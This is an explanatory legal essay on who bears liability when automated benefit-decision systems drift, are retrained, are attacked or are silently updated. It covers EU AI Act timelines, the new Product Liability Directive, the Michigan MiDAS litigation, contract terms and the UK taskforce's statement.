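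Article 15 also lists data poisoning, poisoned components and inputs crafted to make a model err. Providers must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". That wording leaves it open to dispute when measures are required, but it doesn't make a provider responsible for every attack that succeeds.

The rules on records would help an auditor more than a claimant. Providers must keep the technical documentation, including a description of their changes, for ten years. The minimum for logs is only six months. Years later, an auditor could still learn that the supplier had raised the weight on irregular income in month seven, but the log of the cleaner's score might be deleted before a tribunal heard her appeal.

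Monitoring is the most important duty for data drift, because it applies even if nobody has changed the software. The supplier can rarely do it alone. After the payroll change, the office knew which flagged claims turned out to be correct, while the supplier knew only the scores. If the office doesn't share the outcomes, the supplier's monitoring will show the model working normally. The office also has a duty over input data, which it may have breached by introducing a form that recorded a son's arrival as a house move.

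A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an update made the model flag foreigners unlawfully, that would probably count as such a breach. The 240 wrong refusals caused by careless summaries are harder to classify, because the right to a hardship payment comes from national law and the supplier could argue that it had nothing to report.

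The instructions for use must describe the changes that the provider planned in advance, but the Act does not expressly require the provider to give notice on the day it makes each one. An office could learn in January that the supplier may adjust a weight at some point, and then not notice when the supplier adjusts it in June.

Regulators can fine providers that breach their main duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small firms. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities. A claimant can complain to the regulator, but the Act gives her no right to damages.

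### What applies before December 2027

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems in the Act's third chapter. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new date for stand-alone systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, is 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

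The articles on monitoring and serious incidents are in a different chapter, and it is less clear when they start to apply. The Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of August 2026 for provisions without their own date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the third chapter. If the postponement also covers those rules, a supplier has no high-risk system to monitor until December 2027.

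The European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but the plans remain compulsory and the Commission must publish guidance on them by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. That gives suppliers of benefits systems three months to adapt their plans to the guidance. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as its visa system, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in use before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

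In the meantime, data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and secure, and discrimination law covers an authority's decisions whatever software it uses. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so a firm whose language model writes the office's summaries must keep the model's documentation up to date for companies that build systems on it. Updated documentation could alert the supplier to a new version, but the firm has no matching duty to tell the office.

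### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people for certain harm from defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. It applies to products released from 9 December 2026. (The original wording would have left products released on that exact day under neither the old directive nor the new one, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

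A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by the same date. If a country is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, though she may be able to sue the state for losses its delay caused. Products released before then stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have disagreed about whether software is a product under it. The new directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity.

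A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer of Matthias's learning lift therefore could not escape liability for a passenger's injury merely by pointing out that the lift had altered its own parameters.

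Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something still within their control, such as an update, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a change, or if it is merely able to supply updates. It can therefore be liable for a dangerous fault that it could have repaired remotely, even if it never changed the software after release.

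This does not oblige suppliers to keep improving their products, because a model is not defective solely because a better version exists. A supplier also escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defence. The defence might cover the scanned-signature trick while it was unknown, but a supplier that still controlled the software would struggle to rely on it once researchers had published the trick.

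The rules on evidence favour claimants more than most national laws do. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while the court protects trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the supplier does not comply, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the supplier can rebut that presumption.

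If an update makes a person ill, she could rely on these rules instead of the replay of old versions that the cleaner needed. She could ask for the supplier's change log and test results, and a supplier that had deleted them might find it hard to rebut a presumption. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product's release, but a substantial modification restarts that period.

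An office that builds its own model is probably outside these rules. The directive counts anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer, but it covers only products that enter the market or come into use in the course of a commercial activity, and deciding claims for hardship payments is hardly commercial. A claimant might therefore have a product claim over a model the office bought, but not over an identical one its staff built.

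### The harm that product law leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A refused payment does not fall into any of these categories. According to the preamble, discrimination and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage) do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

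Suppose a faulty update leads a reviewer to refuse three people who were each entitled to €600. The first borrows from a friend and wins her appeal a month later. The second loses his flat. The third develops clinical depression and misses two months of work. Only the third has suffered damage the directive covers, and her claim could include her lost wages. She would still have to establish that the summaries lacked the safety people could expect and that the refusal caused her illness. The second person's loss may be larger, but losing a tenancy is not damage to property. The office cannot use the directive to recover its own costs either, because only natural persons are entitled to compensation.

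A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the others. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, covering any kind of damage that national law recognised. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Industry groups objected to more rules on top of the AI Act and the new product law, and governments did not agree on the text. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

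Claims against a supplier for a lost home or for discrimination therefore depend on each country's own law, and two people harmed by the same update could get different results in France and Germany. In France, fault can make a person liable for purely financial loss. German tort law protects a list of interests such as health and property, so a claimant with only a financial loss usually needs another basis for her claim, such as the breach of a statute meant to protect people like her. It is an open question whether particular duties in the AI Act qualify as this kind of protection.

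### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The best-known attempt to make both a government and its contractors pay for harm caused by an automated benefits system comes from the United States. Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013. When the system flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who didn't answer, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, were found to have committed fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could treat people's earnings as if they had been spread evenly over time. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

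Accounts of the case usually give an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure came from an early review of 22,427 out of about 53,600 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The fuller official review, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings later reversed |
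|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

That is about 44,000 reversals. Most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The system was therefore much worse at detecting intent than at detecting overpayments. The investigators' lower rate may partly reflect which cases they received, and 44 per cent is still a very poor result for human review. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total, so almost all the reversals came from the agency reopening files that nobody had challenged.

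Grant Bauserman and others sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which had demanded $19,910 from him. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, then cancelled the demand that September and returned his money. The state argued that he could use the ordinary procedures for benefit disputes. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of its constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement of the right to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The majority found benefit appeals inadequate because the claimants were challenging the seizure of their property without a fair process, not a decision about benefits. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have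 applied the test that lower courts already used, and refused damages under it.

The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports about 3,000 claimants, so the average was roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. About 40,000 people had been wrongly accused. The settlement was for people from whom the state had taken money (Michigan Public, *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*, 2022). A six-month deadline had already excluded one of the three men who brought the case.

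Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued the contractors and individual officials in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. CSG, which had managed the project, and FAST, which had built the system, both argued that the agency had made the decisions. In the court's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the judge refused to dismiss the claims against them. CSG had helped to write a specification that required fraud findings without staff involvement, and had recommended spreading people's earnings. It had also suggested a clearer questionnaire, but the agency ignored the suggestion. FAST had configured almost all of the system and promised that its letters would be delivered as the law required.

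The judge's reasoning would matter in a case about a later update. A contractor can be a legal cause of harm even when a public body takes the final step, as long as that step was foreseeable. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The judge rejected this defense because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and federal law required proper notice. An American court could reject the same defense from a supplier that installs an unlawful threshold on request.

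This established only that a jury could have found the contractors liable, not that they were. In 2023 an appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no clearly established law covered these claimants' situation (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. The contractors settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), paying four people $180,000 in total (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). FAST's lawyers said the claimants had conceded that FAST was not responsible.

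MiDAS was faulty from its launch, so the litigation did not address who pays when a system that worked at launch later goes wrong. Such a case would be harder for claimants. In the MiDAS litigation, CSG's recommendations and FAST's promises were in documents from before the launch, but an unannounced update may leave no document.

### How contracts divide the loss

A contract can make a supplier pay for losses that no statute covers, but it can also protect the supplier. When a model drifts, who bears the loss depends mostly on how the supplier's promise about performance was worded. If the supplier promised only that the model would pass its acceptance tests, it kept its promise, and the office bears the losses from the payroll change. If it promised that at least half of the flags would be right every month, it broke that promise when the share fell to 39 per cent. Few suppliers would accept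 such a term cheaply, since they cannot control how local employers pay their staff. A more realistic contract would require the office to share its results each month and the supplier to offer a repair within a fixed time, at a price agreed in advance.

The office needs advance notice of updates, a test of each update on its own past claims, and the right to return to the previous version. It also needs the old versions, or at least the right to have the supplier rerun claims on them. Without these terms, it may be unable to prove that an update caused its losses. If other people sue the office, an indemnity (a promise by the supplier to cover their legal claims) can help. Most suppliers cap their total liability and exclude indirect losses.

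Suppose the office pays its supplier €120,000 a year, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. A silent update leads to the 240 wrong refusals:

| Cost to the office | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rereading 1,800 files (900 hours at €40) | €36,000 |
| Compensation for ten evicted families (€15,000 each) | €150,000 |
| Total | €186,000 |

Even if the supplier accepts that it broke the contract, the office bears €66,000. This rises to €150,000 if a court treats the compensation as an indirect loss. The table leaves out the 240 late payments because the office owed that money anyway. However, any payments the faulty version made to people who were not entitled to them would be a loss.

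The supplier may have the same problem with its own suppliers. If a large firm provides the language model on standard terms that allow changes without notice and exclude nearly all liability, the supplier cannot safely promise the office much more. A careful buyer would ask to see those terms before signing. Once the AI Act's duties begin, a provider of a high-risk system will need written agreements with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs, but the Act does not specify who should pay when a component changes.

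Under the Product Liability Directive, a supplier cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Companies that share liability can then claim from one another under national law. However, a small software firm can agree in advance with a manufacturer that uses its component that the manufacturer will not claim from it.

### When an attacker contributed

Attackers often can't be found or have no money, so victims look to the supplier and the office. Under the Product Liability Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. If criminals exploit a known security hole that the supplier failed to close, the supplier owes the claimant full compensation for any injury the directive covers, and can try to recover the money from the criminals. But the claimant must first establish a defect, and a system is not defective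 just because an attack got past sound defences.

The office also counts as a third party. If its staff ignored the supplier's warning about hidden text, the supplier would still owe an injured claimant the same amount, though it might have a claim against the office. Only the fault of the claimant, or of someone she is responsible for, can reduce her compensation.

Under English negligence law, by contrast, people are not generally liable for failing to prevent a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing. Courts make exceptions, for example where the defendant controlled the wrongdoer or had taken on responsibility for protecting the victim. A supplier that agreed in its contract to filter hidden instructions may have taken on responsibility for protecting the office, but it is much less likely to have done so for claimants it never dealt with.

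### The UK taskforce's statement

The UK has neither an AI Act nor the new directive. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that the Ministry of Justice supports, published its legal statement on liability for AI harms (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement concludes that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). It does not bind courts, but they have often cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

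That conclusion is more convincing for companies with contracts than for benefit claimants. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers non-deliberate harm under private law. It leaves out public law, so it does not address when an authority may lawfully rely on a changed system. SCL explains that strict product liability in the UK mostly covers AI inside physical goods, not software alone. A claimant who sued the supplier for negligence would usually fail if her loss was purely financial, because English law rarely recognises a duty of care between strangers for such losses.

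Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version covers two subjects that could matter to public bodies more fully than the draft did. One is non-delegable duties, where a body stays liable for a task even after hiring a competent contractor to do it. The other is material contribution, an approach to causation that can help a claimant who cannot prove that any one of several combined causes was necessary. The cleaner's refusal, after a retraining and a new form, looks like such a case. But courts have developed the approach mainly for injury and disease, so she could not count on it for a missed payment.

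### Four changes at the hardship office

Suppose the office is in the EU, the date is early 2028, and the supplier released its system after both sets of rules had begun to apply. Whatever has changed, the office still owes every entitled claimant her payment. The supplier's duties vary:

| Change | To the regulator | To the office | To an injured claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: the new payroll | Monitor results and correct the model if it no longer meets the Act's requirements | Only what it promised about performance after delivery | Usually nothing, unless safety required an update |
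| Loop: retraining on opened claims | Reduce the loop and mitigate what remains | A repair, if the contract requires competent retraining | Compensation, if the retrained model is defective |
| Attack: hidden text in a letter | Have appropriate defences, and report any serious incident | Losses from missing defences, up to the cap | Full compensation if a missing defence was a defect |
| Silent update: new summaries | Check whether the change needs a new assessment, and correct any breach | Notice and costs, if the contract provides for them | Compensation if the update made the system defective |

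"Injured" in the last column has the directive's narrow meaning, so most people the office wrongly refused would get nothing from the supplier. The office would have to pay them any compensation national law requires, then try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier.

The supplier's duties could also shrink. If the office lowers the threshold to 0.25 and becomes the provider as a result, the supplier can argue that its promises covered only the system it delivered. An office that wants to adjust the threshold should therefore make sure the contract states which settings it may change without losing its claims against the supplier.
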